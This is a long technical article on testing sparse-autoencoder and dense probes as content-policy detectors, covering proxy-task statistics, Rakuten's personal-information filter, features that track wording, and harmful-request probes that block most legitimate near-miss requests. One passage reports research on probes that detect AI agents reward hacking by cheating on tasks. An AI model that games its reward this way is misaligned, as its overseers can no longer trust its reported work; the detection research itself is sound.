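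A method can win on one proxy task by luck. If two methods were equally good, each would win a given task about half the time, but the same method would win five independent tasks in a row only about 6% of the time. Small test sets make lucky wins more likely. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test had 149 positive and 373 negative passages, and an AUROC of 0.9 on a set that size has a standard error of about 0.018.

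Using several tasks can also show where a method works, provided the tasks differ in ways that affect its performance. If Tillman and Mossing had tested only moderation, pooling would have looked like a safe default. Their tests on film reviews revealed a weakness and suggested its cause.

But a large number of tasks is less reassuring than it sounds, because their errors may be related, as the formatting cue in Anthropic's synthetic datasets showed. Let a proxy's error be the difference between a method's lead on the proxy and its lead on the target task. If SAE features lead by 0.03 on the proxy but trail by 0.02 on real messages, the error is 0.05. Suppose that the errors of m proxies each have standard deviation σ and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their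 average:

σ²[1/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ]

With σ = 0.05, the average error has the following standard deviation:

| Number of proxies | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Related errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.041 |
| 113 | 0.005 | 0.039 |

As m grows, the variance approaches ρσ² rather than zero, because averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each task but not the errors they share. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging 113 proxies reduces the variance less than averaging two independent ones would. Five proxies with a correlation of 0.1 would bring the standard deviation down to 0.026, so a few tasks from very different sources can be better than a hundred similar ones.

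Nobody has measured ρ for the 113 datasets, but the main tests all read the last token at the same layer of the same model and used SAEs from the same collection. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objected to testing only one layer. A concept might have a few clear features at one layer and only weak traces at another, so choosing the wrong layer would hurt a probe limited to a few features more than a dense probe. Someone replied, agreeing in principle but expecting the effect to be small.

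Three of the tasks share a flaw in their data because they come from one collection of news articles. The same SAE feature classified all three with an AUROC of about 0.99, but it apparently tracks the length of a text rather than its topic, so the three results rely on the same shortcut and shouldn't be counted as separate successes.

Subhash and Josh first reported favourable results for SAE probes in a post covering more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time overall and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of the datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's tools. A few months later, after expanding the work into the full paper, they added a note to the post withdrawing that conclusion, because the promising results had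 repeatedly disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. A weak baseline favours SAEs on every dataset, so averaging over more datasets would not have corrected the error.

### What an average over the 113 tasks hides

The suite has become a standard test. Chanin found it the most reliable of the SAEBench scores he examined, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses it to compare a new way of learning features with existing SAEs. An average over many kinds of task is more useful for such comparisons than for a team with one policy to enforce.

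Only four of the 113 tasks closely resemble enforcing a content policy: detecting toxic messages, hate speech, offensive language and spam. Detecting fake news and clickbait is the next closest, since some platforms have rules about them. Other tasks involve judging something a policy wouldn't cover, such as whether a tweet expresses happiness. Many others are even less similar. In 21 tasks, the detector only has to recognise a phrase such as "credit card" or "blood pressure", which a simple word search could do. In some, the text is just a name, and the detector has to know, for example, that Jimmy Butler plays basketball. These tasks test the model's knowledge of the world more than its ability to interpret a message.

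The methods rank differently on different kinds of task. Here are some examples from the comparison of pooling methods, ordered roughly from most to least like a policy:

| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Is this message spam? | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Is the described behaviour wrong? | 0.833 | 0.784 | 0.860 |
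| Does this tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Does this athlete play basketball? | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

On hate speech, pooled SAE features score 0.066 higher than a last-token probe, but an attention-pooled probe scores higher than both. A team that compared the SAE features only with the last-token probe would report an improvement and miss the stronger baseline. All methods score low, probably because the dataset labels offensive language separately from hate speech, so many of the negatives are offensive but not hate speech. Those negatives make this one of the most useful tasks in the suite for choosing a policy detector.

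Spam detection is a poor choice even though it resembles a policy, because all three methods are nearly perfect on it. The last-token dense probe also already scores about 0.99 or more on 21 of the 46 datasets in this comparison, and including these tasks pulls the average difference between methods towards zero.

The average can also hide a difference that would decide which method to use. Suppose SAE probes were better by 0.05 on the four tasks most like a policy and worse by 0.002 on the other 109. The average change would be (4 × 0.05 − 109 × 0.002) / 113, or about −0.0002, and a reader would conclude that SAEs make no difference. Nothing in the published results suggests a pattern this favourable to SAEs, but the average alone could not rule it out. A team with a policy on threats would learn more from the separate scores on toxicity, hate speech and offensive language, with an attention-pooled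 probe in each comparison.

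## Rakuten's filter for personal information, tested on real messages

The 113 datasets show which detector does best on each proxy task, but not whether it would also do best on a platform's real messages. Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, was able to check this when it built a filter to remove personal information from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, it couldn't train a detector on its customers' real names and addresses, so the company Goodfire trained several detectors on synthetic messages and compared them on both synthetic and real ones. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), SAE probes lost less performance on real messages than the other probes did, and Rakuten deployed them.

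Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in this result.

### A label for every token

The detector gives each token one of five labels: name, address, phone number, email address or none. Labeling whole messages would be simpler, but then Rakuten could only block a message or let it through. With token labels, it can delete "Kenji Mori" from "Deliver it to Kenji Mori on Friday" and pass on the rest. Rakuten cared most about recall, because a missed phone number is a leak, while deleting a harmless word may make the agent's answer slightly worse.

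The detectors read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, so every message has to go through this model as well as the one that answers the user.

Goodfire trained an SAE on layer 12 of Llama, using general web text and Japanese text. An activation there has 4,096 entries, and the SAE has eight times as many features, or 32,768. The team then compared these detectors:

| Detector | Input | Classifier |
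|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | SAE features | Random forest (many decision trees that vote) |
| Activation probe | Full activations | XGBoost (trees that correct the errors of earlier trees) |
| Two attention probes | SAE features in one, full activations in the other | A probe that learns which tokens to attend to |
| DeBERTa | The text itself | A smaller language model, fine-tuned on the task |

The team also tried logistic regression on both features and activations, but tree-based models did better. The activation probe is therefore tree-based, unlike the dense linear probe in the earlier studies.

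Goodfire cut the test messages into pieces of up to 128 tokens, each overlapping the next by 32, so that a name or address of up to 32 tokens always appears whole in at least one piece. Activations tend to grow in size over a long text, which alone can make a probe trained on short texts fail. Cutting up the messages mostly removes this problem. A related problem hurt the performance of Kramár and colleagues' probes on very long prompts.

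### What counts as finding an address

Goodfire scored the detectors on whole items, such as a complete address, in two ways. An exact match requires the detector to find precisely where the item begins and ends. A partial match requires it to flag at least half of the item's tokens as personal information of any kind. For an invented address of ten tokens, the two scores work like this:

| Tokens flagged | Exact match | Partial match | Address tokens that leak |
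|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| All ten and two neighbouring words | No | Yes | 0 |
| Six of the ten | No | Yes | 4 |
| Four of the ten | No | No | 6 |

Rakuten wants to prevent leaks of personal information, and neither score measures these directly. Exact matching penalises a detector for deleting two extra words, even though this leaks nothing, while partial matching gives full credit to a detector that leaves the house number in the message. The share of address tokens left in the text would be a better measure.

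### From synthetic to real messages

All three test sets contained English and Japanese. The easiest consisted of synthetic messages written by the same language model as the training data. Another mixed such messages with synthetic ones that imitated the format of Rakuten's real data and how often each kind of personal information appears in it. The hardest consisted of real messages, which varied more in format and length.

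The SAE probe had better recall than the activation probe and both attention probes, and its scores fell less between the synthetic and the real messages. A probe whose scores fall less can still be worse if it started lower. But the SAE probe was already ahead of the activation probe on synthetic data in the two languages together, so its lead must have grown on real messages. The synthetic test therefore ranked these two probes correctly but understated the difference between them.

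On synthetic English messages, the SAE probe did not beat the activation probe. A team that used only English in its proxy task, perhaps because English data are easier to generate and check, would have had no reason to choose the SAE probe, which later did better on Rakuten's messages.

The attention probe that used SAE features also did worse than the SAE probe with a random forest, so the choice of classifier mattered as well as the features. Goodfire suspects that attention probes suit this task less well than the tasks they were designed for. It had tried many settings and several variants, and had weighted rare labels more heavily in training, which would normally help recall.

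Goodfire kept the classifier that worked best for each kind of input, but doesn't say which data it used to choose. If it used the real test messages, the winning scores are somewhat too high, a problem Kantamneni and colleagues avoided by choosing methods on validation data. This bias could explain a small lead, but probably not a large one.

Few other teams can make this comparison. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on removing personal information from payments by AI agents, tests its filter on 2,000 synthetic samples, 36% of which contain such information. That share is an estimate, and the paper warns that its F1 scores won't carry over if real traffic is different. *REDACT* (2026), a synthetic benchmark in 25 languages, includes tools for checking whether detectors rank in the same order on real data. It reports no results from them yet, because public collections of real data cover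 too few languages, subjects and kinds of information.

### The fine-tuned model did as well or better

DeBERTa had about the same recall as the SAE probe on exact matches and higher recall on partial matches. In a made-up example, a filter receives 1,000 items of personal information, and both detectors match 800 exactly. DeBERTa flags at least half of each item for 950 items, and the SAE probe does so for 900. DeBERTa therefore catches 50 more items that the SAE probe mostly or entirely misses. It may get their boundaries wrong, but it still removes much of the information that would otherwise leak.

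Rakuten therefore had no reason to prefer the SAE probe for its recall. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page for prospective customers, still lists "best-in-class recall" among the results. That is true only compared with other probes, but the study itself acknowledges that people shouldn't use probes in some settings.

Goodfire's main argument for probes is that they are easy to add. Once Llama is running, a probe for another rule adds almost no computation and can't affect the existing probes. A company that wants its fine-tuned model to detect something new has to either retrain it and check that it hasn't become worse at its old task, or run a second model. This difference matters to a platform with thirty rules, but for one rule DeBERTa looks like the simpler choice. It is probably also cheaper to run, since it is considerably smaller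 than Llama.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily need much data either. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) fine-tuned an information-extraction model with 0.3 billion parameters on 4,910 synthetic texts to recognise 42 kinds of personal information. The resulting model had the highest F1 of five systems on a public benchmark, including OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The comparison didn't include an SAE probe.

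Another possible advantage of the SAE probe is that people can inspect its features for spurious correlations. Goodfire says the features were very interpretable but leaves those results out of the study. A random forest combines its features through many trees, so even if the features were well described, its decisions would be harder to follow than those of the three-question tree that Bricken and colleagues drew.

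### Comparison with prompted models

Many companies detect personal information by asking a language model to find it. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 51% when Goodfire prompted it to do this. The SAE probe, using the same model's activations, reached 96%.

An F1 of 96% also limits how many items the probe can have missed. For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is perfect. With a precision of 1,

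F1 = 2r / (1 + r), so r = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.96 / 1.04 ≈ 0.92

The probe therefore found at least 92% of the items under whichever matching rule Goodfire used for this score. Goodfire doesn't specify the test set in its discussion of the comparison, so the probe may find a smaller share in real messages.

Goodfire presents the gap between 51% and 96% as a sign that a model's activations contain information that prompting doesn't bring out. They evidently do, but the comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the prompted model didn't. DeBERTa reached a similar score through training, without anyone reading its activations. Comparing the probe with Llama fine-tuned on the same examples would be a fairer test of what activations add. Goodfire notes that fine-tuning can work well for this task.

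Prompting larger models worked much better. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 performed about as well as the probe but cost roughly 10 and 500 times as much, respectively. (The customer page gives the range as 15 to 500.) Both models date from 2025, so the ratios would be different with current models and prices. An activation probe on the same small model is just as cheap, so the saving doesn't come from SAEs.

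### Why the result differs from earlier ones

Goodfire was surprised that SAE probes won, because they had lost in Google DeepMind's test and on most of the 113 datasets. It suggests four reasons for the win, and experiments in the appendix are relevant to some of them.

One possible explanation is that moving from synthetic to real messages may be a larger shift than the earlier studies tested. The SAE probe did lose less in that move, as we'd expect if this were the reason. But it was already ahead on synthetic messages in the two languages, where there was no shift. Shifts also made SAE probes do worse than dense ones in the earlier studies, so it's hard to see why a larger shift would favour them unless it was also of a different kind.

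Japanese is a more promising explanation. Meta doesn't list it among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports, and the SAE probe beat the activation probe on synthetic Japanese messages but not on English ones. However, the Japanese test also used the chat version of Llama, a slightly different SAE design and a larger dictionary, so the difference may not come from the language alone. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language in three of their eight tests on shifted data, so Goodfire isn't quite right that the earlier studies covered only English.

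The SAE's training text may matter more than the language itself. The "living room" feature may have failed in French because its SAE was trained mostly on English text, whereas Goodfire deliberately included Japanese. Goodfire's SAE could learn from a large amount of unlabelled Japanese text before the probe was trained on any labels, while the activation probe learned only from the synthetic messages. That would be an advantage for SAEs, though it requires suitable text and a new SAE.

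The size of the dictionary could also matter. Goodfire's main SAE has 8 features for each entry of the activation, compared with about 32 in most earlier work. In a larger dictionary, one concept tends to split into several features, perhaps one for mobile numbers and another for landlines, and a probe trained on few examples may learn only some of these features. No experiment in the appendix tests this by changing only the dictionary's size. The SAE in the Japanese test had 32 features per entry and still won, but only on synthetic data.

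Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE size hardly mattered on their tasks. Their smallest SAE had about 4.6 features per entry, fewer than Goodfire's, and a probe built on it showed no advantage when they flipped training labels. But for shifted data they used an SAE with about 37 features per entry, so a smaller one might have transferred better. Training two SAEs that differ only in size and testing both on Rakuten's messages would show whether size matters for this task.

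Goodfire also suggests that labelling tokens is different from labelling whole prompts. This is plausible because a phone number feature is most useful at the number itself, and token labels avoid the choice of how to pool its activations across the prompt. Goodfire describes the earlier studies as using max pooling, though Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token in their main tests. No experiment in the appendix compares the two kinds of labels. Goodfire could compare them using its existing data by labelling each message according to whether it contains any personal information and giving the message its highest token score.

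Myra Deng, who worked on the study, gave another explanation on the Latent Space podcast in February 2026. She said that the SAE probe worked well largely because the data were noisy, and that Goodfire had not seen the same benefit with good datasets. The appendix offers some support for this. When the team mislabeled between 1% and 50% of the personal information in the training data, SAE probes generally did better than activation probes, even in English.

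Nearly all of these tests used random forests for both kinds of input, which favoured the SAE probes because XGBoost had worked better on activations. The simulated labelling errors were also fairly harmless for a filter, because they only turned one kind of personal information into another. A phone number labelled as an address still teaches the detector that the number is personal. Goodfire didn't simulate annotators overlooking the number, which would teach the detector that it isn't personal.

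Deng also said that activation probes had beaten SAE probes in many of Goodfire's other attempts, including some at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. The Rakuten study is good evidence that SAE probes can outperform activation probes on real data, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because it is a published success from a company that had also seen several failures.

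### From phone numbers to threats

Phone numbers are unusually easy to define. People can mostly recognise one from its form, and two careful annotators will rarely disagree. Rakuten's rule also removes every address, so the filter doesn't have to distinguish whose it is. A social media policy against publishing people's home addresses has to allow a café to post its own address, but even a perfect address detector would flag that post along with one that reveals where an ex-partner lives.

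Personal information is harder to detect when the text only implies it. *REDACT* covers 51 kinds of information, including some that a text reveals without stating them. The best system on it, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 of 0.636 for partly overlapping matches. This isn't directly comparable with Goodfire's 96%, but it suggests that Goodfire's task was much easier, because it covered only four kinds of information, which people usually write out in full. Rule-based detectors did worst on the implied information and on the most sensitive kinds.

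Intent and context can also depend on text that the Rakuten filter processes separately, because it splits text into pieces of 128 tokens. "I'll be waiting outside" may be in a different piece from the earlier message that makes it a threat. A detector could correctly flag the place in that sentence and still be unable to distinguish a threat from a friend's offer of a lift.

The study is more useful for policies if a team applies it to parts of a policy. For example, detecting "a threat that names a time or place" partly involves finding the words that name the time or place, which resembles Rakuten's task. SAE features may work well for that part, particularly in a language that the model handles poorly. Goodfire's result provides little evidence about whether they can also detect the threat.

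Later work on harmful text is less encouraging for methods that learn concepts without labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a model's individual neurons as detectors, chosen by what activates them and how they affect the model's output. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Like SAE features, they have the weakness that nobody chose them to match a particular policy.

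Goodfire has since built probes for a concept that does depend on what an agent is trying to do. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an AI agent is cheating on its task to get a reward. The researchers found a clear signal of the cheating in the models' activations. This may be easier to detect than a user's intent, because the model is itself cheating, whereas it has to infer from the text what a user means to do.

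Rakuten's filter was still checking all user queries every day in February 2026, according to Deng. Measuring how much personal information it misses in use would be the best test of the original proxy, but people would have to read a sample of the messages that the filter had passed as clean. Checking only what the filter deleted would reveal its false alarms but not the personal information it missed.

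## Features that follow the wording and miss the concept

A feature that responds to the form of a phone number is good enough for a filter like Rakuten's, but threats have no fixed form. A feature that seems to detect threats in one comparison can turn out to detect violent vocabulary in another.

### Choosing features by contrast

The usual way to find a feature for a concept is the one Kantamneni and colleagues used for their k-sparse probes: compare activations on texts with and without the concept, and keep the features that differ most. A plain difference favours features that have large values everywhere, so many researchers divide it by the typical spread of the values, which gives Cohen's d:

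d = (mean on positives − mean on negatives) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 3.0 on threats and 1.0 on harmless texts, with a standard deviation of 2.5, then Cohen's d is 0.8. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The result depends heavily on the negatives. Suppose a team measures how often three features are active in four kinds of text (the numbers are invented):

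| Feature | Specific threats | Recipes and match reports | Reports of other people's threats | Friendly promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent words | 95% | 3% | 90% | 4% |
| "I will" | 80% | 10% | 15% | 85% |
| Speaker announces harm | 75% | 1% | 20% | 2% |

When the negatives are recipes and match reports, the feature for violent words has the largest difference, at 92 points. When the negatives are reports of threats, its difference is only 5 points, and the feature for "I will" has the largest, at 65. But the "I will" feature also activates on "I will pick you up on Friday", and its difference is −5 when the negatives are friendly promises. The feature the team wants doesn't rank first in any of the three comparisons, but it is still the best choice because its smallest difference is 55 points. Ranking features by their smallest difference across several kinds of negatives would find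 it.

Easily detected differences between datasets also explain the academic-formatting feature in Anthropic's bioweapons test and the question-mark feature that Smith and colleagues found. Using SAE features alone, Fomin could tell which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the 14 shortcut features on the Llama model were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so selecting features by the contrast between the two groups would have favoured them.

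OpenAI also noted on its alignment blog in December 2025 that the features with the largest differences may not cause the behaviour a researcher wants to explain, although a filter can still work with features that don't.

### Features for reasoning

Several research groups have used contrast to look for features that represent reasoning. Worked solutions contain a lot of "wait", "let's" and "therefore", so Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the words. Although no rule forbids reasoning, the test carries over to policy concepts such as threats. A policy team would select its features in the same way, and threats, like reasoning, can be phrased in many ways but often come with certain stock words.

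The paper starts with a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Suppose that part of an activation is the same in every reasoning text. This is the cue, with strength a. Another part, with total strength b, varies with the phrasing and spreads over n directions. Suppose also that the SAE has a perfect feature for each direction. Under the penalty λ, the best value for a feature whose true strength is x has the same sign as x and this size:

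|z| = max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

With a = b = 1, n = 100 and λ = 0.4, the cue's feature gets a value of 0.8, which keeps 64% of the cue's squared strength. Each of the other 100 directions has a typical strength of 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so most of their features get a value of zero. Together, these features keep only about 1% of the directions' squared strength. An SAE could similarly keep the word "kill" and lose most of the many ways to imply harm. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for top-k SAEs, but they offer the theory only as motivation because it describes an idealised SAE.

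The researchers took 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning datasets, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, and 1,000 from ordinary web text. They cut each text to 64 tokens, max-pooled the features and kept the 100 features with the highest d. The average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the main combinations of model, layer and dataset. The web texts were easy negatives, since a maths solution differs from a web page in subject and style as well as in reasoning. Using short answers to the same questions as negatives would have removed some of the differences in subject and style.

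Next came a test with inserted cue words. For each feature, the team found the tokens that activated it most strongly and put a few of them into web text, for example three into a passage of 64. It tried eight ways of doing this, such as placing the tokens at the start or scattering them, and recorded the strongest effect. Here are four of the results, as numbers of features out of 100:

| Model and reasoning texts | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
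|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, maths | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, general questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, general questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

In the 14 main combinations, 45% to 90% of the features responded at least slightly to the inserted tokens, and 23% to 66% responded strongly. On the older Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% responded, mostly with small effects.

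The higher figures sound worse than they are, because a small effect is weak evidence that a feature only detects words. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a passage with the inserted tokens outscored one without them about 56% of the time. The size of the effect also depends on whether one uses means or medians. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning texts, so the tokens seem to account for nearly the whole gap between web text and reasoning texts. The medians, which a few very active features affect less, were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the tokens account for only about a third of the gap.

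Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 of the remaining features from each combination and used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. Gemini read texts that activated the feature and guessed what pattern it detected. It then wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and rewrote the reasoning texts to avoid the pattern while keeping their meaning. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original texts. A rewritten text counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

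None of the 248 features passed. One of them was active when a solution worked out how to share 17 sweets between two children, and also on instructions for assembling a bookshelf and checking tyre pressure, as long as they contained phrases like "I need to" and "I should". When Gemini rewrote the sweets problem without those phrases, the feature stayed inactive. From the original sweets solution alone, the feature might have seemed to represent planning a calculation.

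Zero out of 248 is striking, but the standard was strict. A feature that classifies 95% of ordinary texts correctly could still fail when someone searches for exceptions. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Working out which board belongs at the bottom of a bookshelf is arguably reasoning, and some of the rewritten texts give a conclusion without the steps behind it. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, which a test of single features can't rule out.

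A written policy removes some of this ambiguity, because its exclusions specify which texts don't count. Besides searching for exceptions, a team can measure how often a feature is wrong on a random sample of near misses.

### AI agents that search for features

Near misses can help in finding a feature as well as in testing it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents look for the best single feature for each of 20 concepts, including Portuguese text, clinical symptoms and job postings, in SAEs with 131,072 features. An agent wrote its own texts, saw which features they activated, and submitted one. The benchmark then tested that feature on texts the agent hadn't seen: positives, near misses such as English text about Portuguese, and unrelated neutral texts. For comparison, experts chose a feature for each concept from a public catalogue.

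| | Best agent | Expert-chosen features |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| Rank | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |
| Overall | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 85.56 |

Rank measures how prominent the feature is among all the features active on the positive texts, relative to the experts' choice. Steering measures how far adding the feature's direction to the model's activations makes its output express the concept. Selectivity is the score that matters most for a filter:

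selectivity = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1)

A score of 92.91 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965, and 98.92 to about 0.995. This small difference means that the best agent's features put nearly seven times as many pairs in the wrong order. The score also combines near misses with neutral texts, which are easy to rank correctly. If half of the negatives were neutral and a feature ranked all of those correctly, an AUROC of 0.965 would mean it got 7% of the pairs with near misses wrong.

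The agents were often good at writing near misses. For the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a candidate feature that activated at 33 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it.

Interpreting the test results was harder. For Portuguese, the same agent wrote matching texts in three languages, then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English translation (4.5) than on the Portuguese text (3.8). For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 submitted a feature that followed the format of clinical documents. The feature's activation reached 70 on a medical history with no symptoms, but the agent had dismissed this as negligible. In both cases the agent ran the right test but ignored the result, so a team that delegates this work should check the measurements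 itself.

A feature can also pass an agent's own tests but fail on new texts. Three agents submitted Portuguese features that were inactive on an ordinary Portuguese sentence about rain but active on an English warranty statement.

Tan and colleagues score a text by the average of its three highest token activations instead of the maximum. Under max pooling, one Portuguese loanword in a negative text activated a feature strongly enough to lower its AUROC from 1.000 to 0.969. Averaging might similarly help with a harmless message that contains one violent word, but it would do little for a news report that quotes an entire threat.

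### Probes for malicious prompts

Dense probes can follow the wording too. Wang and colleagues, whose probes flagged harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones, also tested them on XSTest, a public collection that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless prompts. When the team asked the models directly whether prompts were malicious, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of each dataset. Those datasets contained no deliberate near misses, but the models evidently had information that the probes didn't use.

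Training probes on near misses helps, at least on near misses from the same source. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes trained on part of XSTest beat a text-only classifier on all four models. Both classes in XSTest contain alarming words, so the probes must have used something other than those words. On OR-Bench, a similar dataset built by other people, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

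*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) provides the most demanding near misses. Schwarz collected 450 pairs of requests, each pair on one topic, in which one request seeks help with something harmful and the other is legitimate work. For example, one might ask how to adapt a malicious program for an attack, and the other how to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz computed the probe's direction by subtracting the average activation of 100 harmless requests from that of 100 harmful ones. This applies selection by contrast to a whole activation vector, with easy negatives from Alpaca.

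The probes for five models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary test data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. Schwarz had set the thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful requests, and they still caught at least 94%, but they also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate requests (69 out of 70 for Llama). The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so a team that relied on XSTest for its near misses would have thought these probes safe to use.

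The harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of pairs, but that doesn't guarantee that a single threshold can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. Suppose two requests about malware score 9 (harmful) and 8 (legitimate), and two about fraud score 6 and 5. Both pairs are in the right order, but topic shifts the score more than intent does, so any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the legitimate malware request.

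Classifiers based on word counts fell much further, from at least 0.976 to between 0.535 and 0.567, so the activations contain more than vocabulary information. Probes trained on the pairs reached 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. The distinction was therefore present in the activations, but probes trained on the easy data had not learned it. Text-only classifiers trained on pairs also did well, with AUROCs of 0.865 to 0.955. Language models wrote the candidate requests, and the harmful and legitimate ones may differ in phrasing as well as in purpose. Schwarz did not test SAE features.

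Better transfer to new datasets doesn't prove that a probe has found the concept. Tillman and Mossing had improved their probes by adding a question after the text. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, varied the wording of the added instruction and tested the probes on datasets left out of training. On Llama, an instruction to label the prompt as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points, and an instruction to label it A or B, without explaining the letters, raised it by 3.6. An irrelevant fact about the ocean made almost no difference. Naming the concept helped only when the probe had to keep false alarms very low. David and Fomin explicitly don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

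### A rule about serious threats

A team with the earlier threat policy could test a candidate feature on texts like these (the examples are invented):

| Test | Text | Violation? | What a feature for violent words does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted cue words | "Kill burn Friday. Whisk the eggs and add the flour." | No | Activates |
| Near miss, figure of speech | "I'm going to murder that pizza on Friday" | No | Activates |
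| Near miss, report | "He told her he would stab her at the station" | No | Activates |
| Threat without violent words | "On Tuesday night your car goes into the river, with you in it" | Yes | Stays inactive |

Each row needs many texts, preferably by several writers, and the team should look at the error rate for each row separately.

How often a feature flags reports of threats matters most where such reports are common. Suppose a platform receives 100 specific threats and 2,000 reports of threats, and the features flag them at the rates in the first table of this section. The feature for violent words flags 95 threats and 1,800 reports, so its precision is 5%. The feature for announcing harm flags 75 threats and 400 reports, so its precision is higher but still only 16%.

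The team could use more than one feature to represent the policy, adding an exclusion to its decision tree so that the detector ignores a text when a feature for reported speech is active. If this removes 90% of the flagged reports and 5% of the flagged threats, about 71 threats and 40 reports remain, and precision rises to 64%. But anyone who discovers the exclusion can phrase a threat as reported speech: "My brother says he'll burn your shop down on Friday, and I'm driving him there." The test set should include threats like this as well as harmless reports.

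## Testing the proxy tasks themselves with planted features

A team can find a good feature for threats only if its SAE has learned one, so it has to choose an SAE before searching for features. Many researchers compare SAEs by their scores on SAEBench. Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, tested whether those scores identify the better SAE. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for part of the test he used artificial activations with features he already knew.

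### The scores in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAEBench* against judging SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity alone. An SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly using only one feature at a time, yet explain nothing. They therefore use eight metrics, which cover how well single features match concepts, how easily a language model can describe the features, how faithfully the SAE reconstructs activations, and how well it keeps different concepts apart. Across more than 200 SAEs, better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores on the other metrics. The Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations from its first few features alone as well as from all of them. It reconstructed slightly worse than other designs but scored best on five of the eight metrics.

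Chanin audited several metrics, including sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). These three are easiest to explain using a threat policy and invented numbers.

Sparse probing measures how accurately a k-sparse probe classifies texts. Suppose k = 1 and the SAE's best feature is active in 90% of threats and 20% of harmless texts. If half of the test texts are threats, a probe that flags every text in which the feature is active has an accuracy of (0.90 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.85. SAEBench originally used five datasets for sparse probing. A later version uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

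SCR tests whether a researcher can remove an irrelevant cue by switching off a few features. It is based on the experiment in which Marks and his co-authors removed gender from a classifier of professions. Suppose every threat in a training set contains swearing and no harmless text does. A probe trained on these texts will partly learn to detect swearing, and on a test set where swearing and threats are unrelated, its accuracy is only 0.70. A probe trained on balanced data reaches 0.95. The researcher finds the ten features that differ most between texts with and without swearing, sets them to zero and tests the biased probe again. If its accuracy rises to 0.80, then

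SCR = (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.40

Removing the features has closed 40% of the gap.

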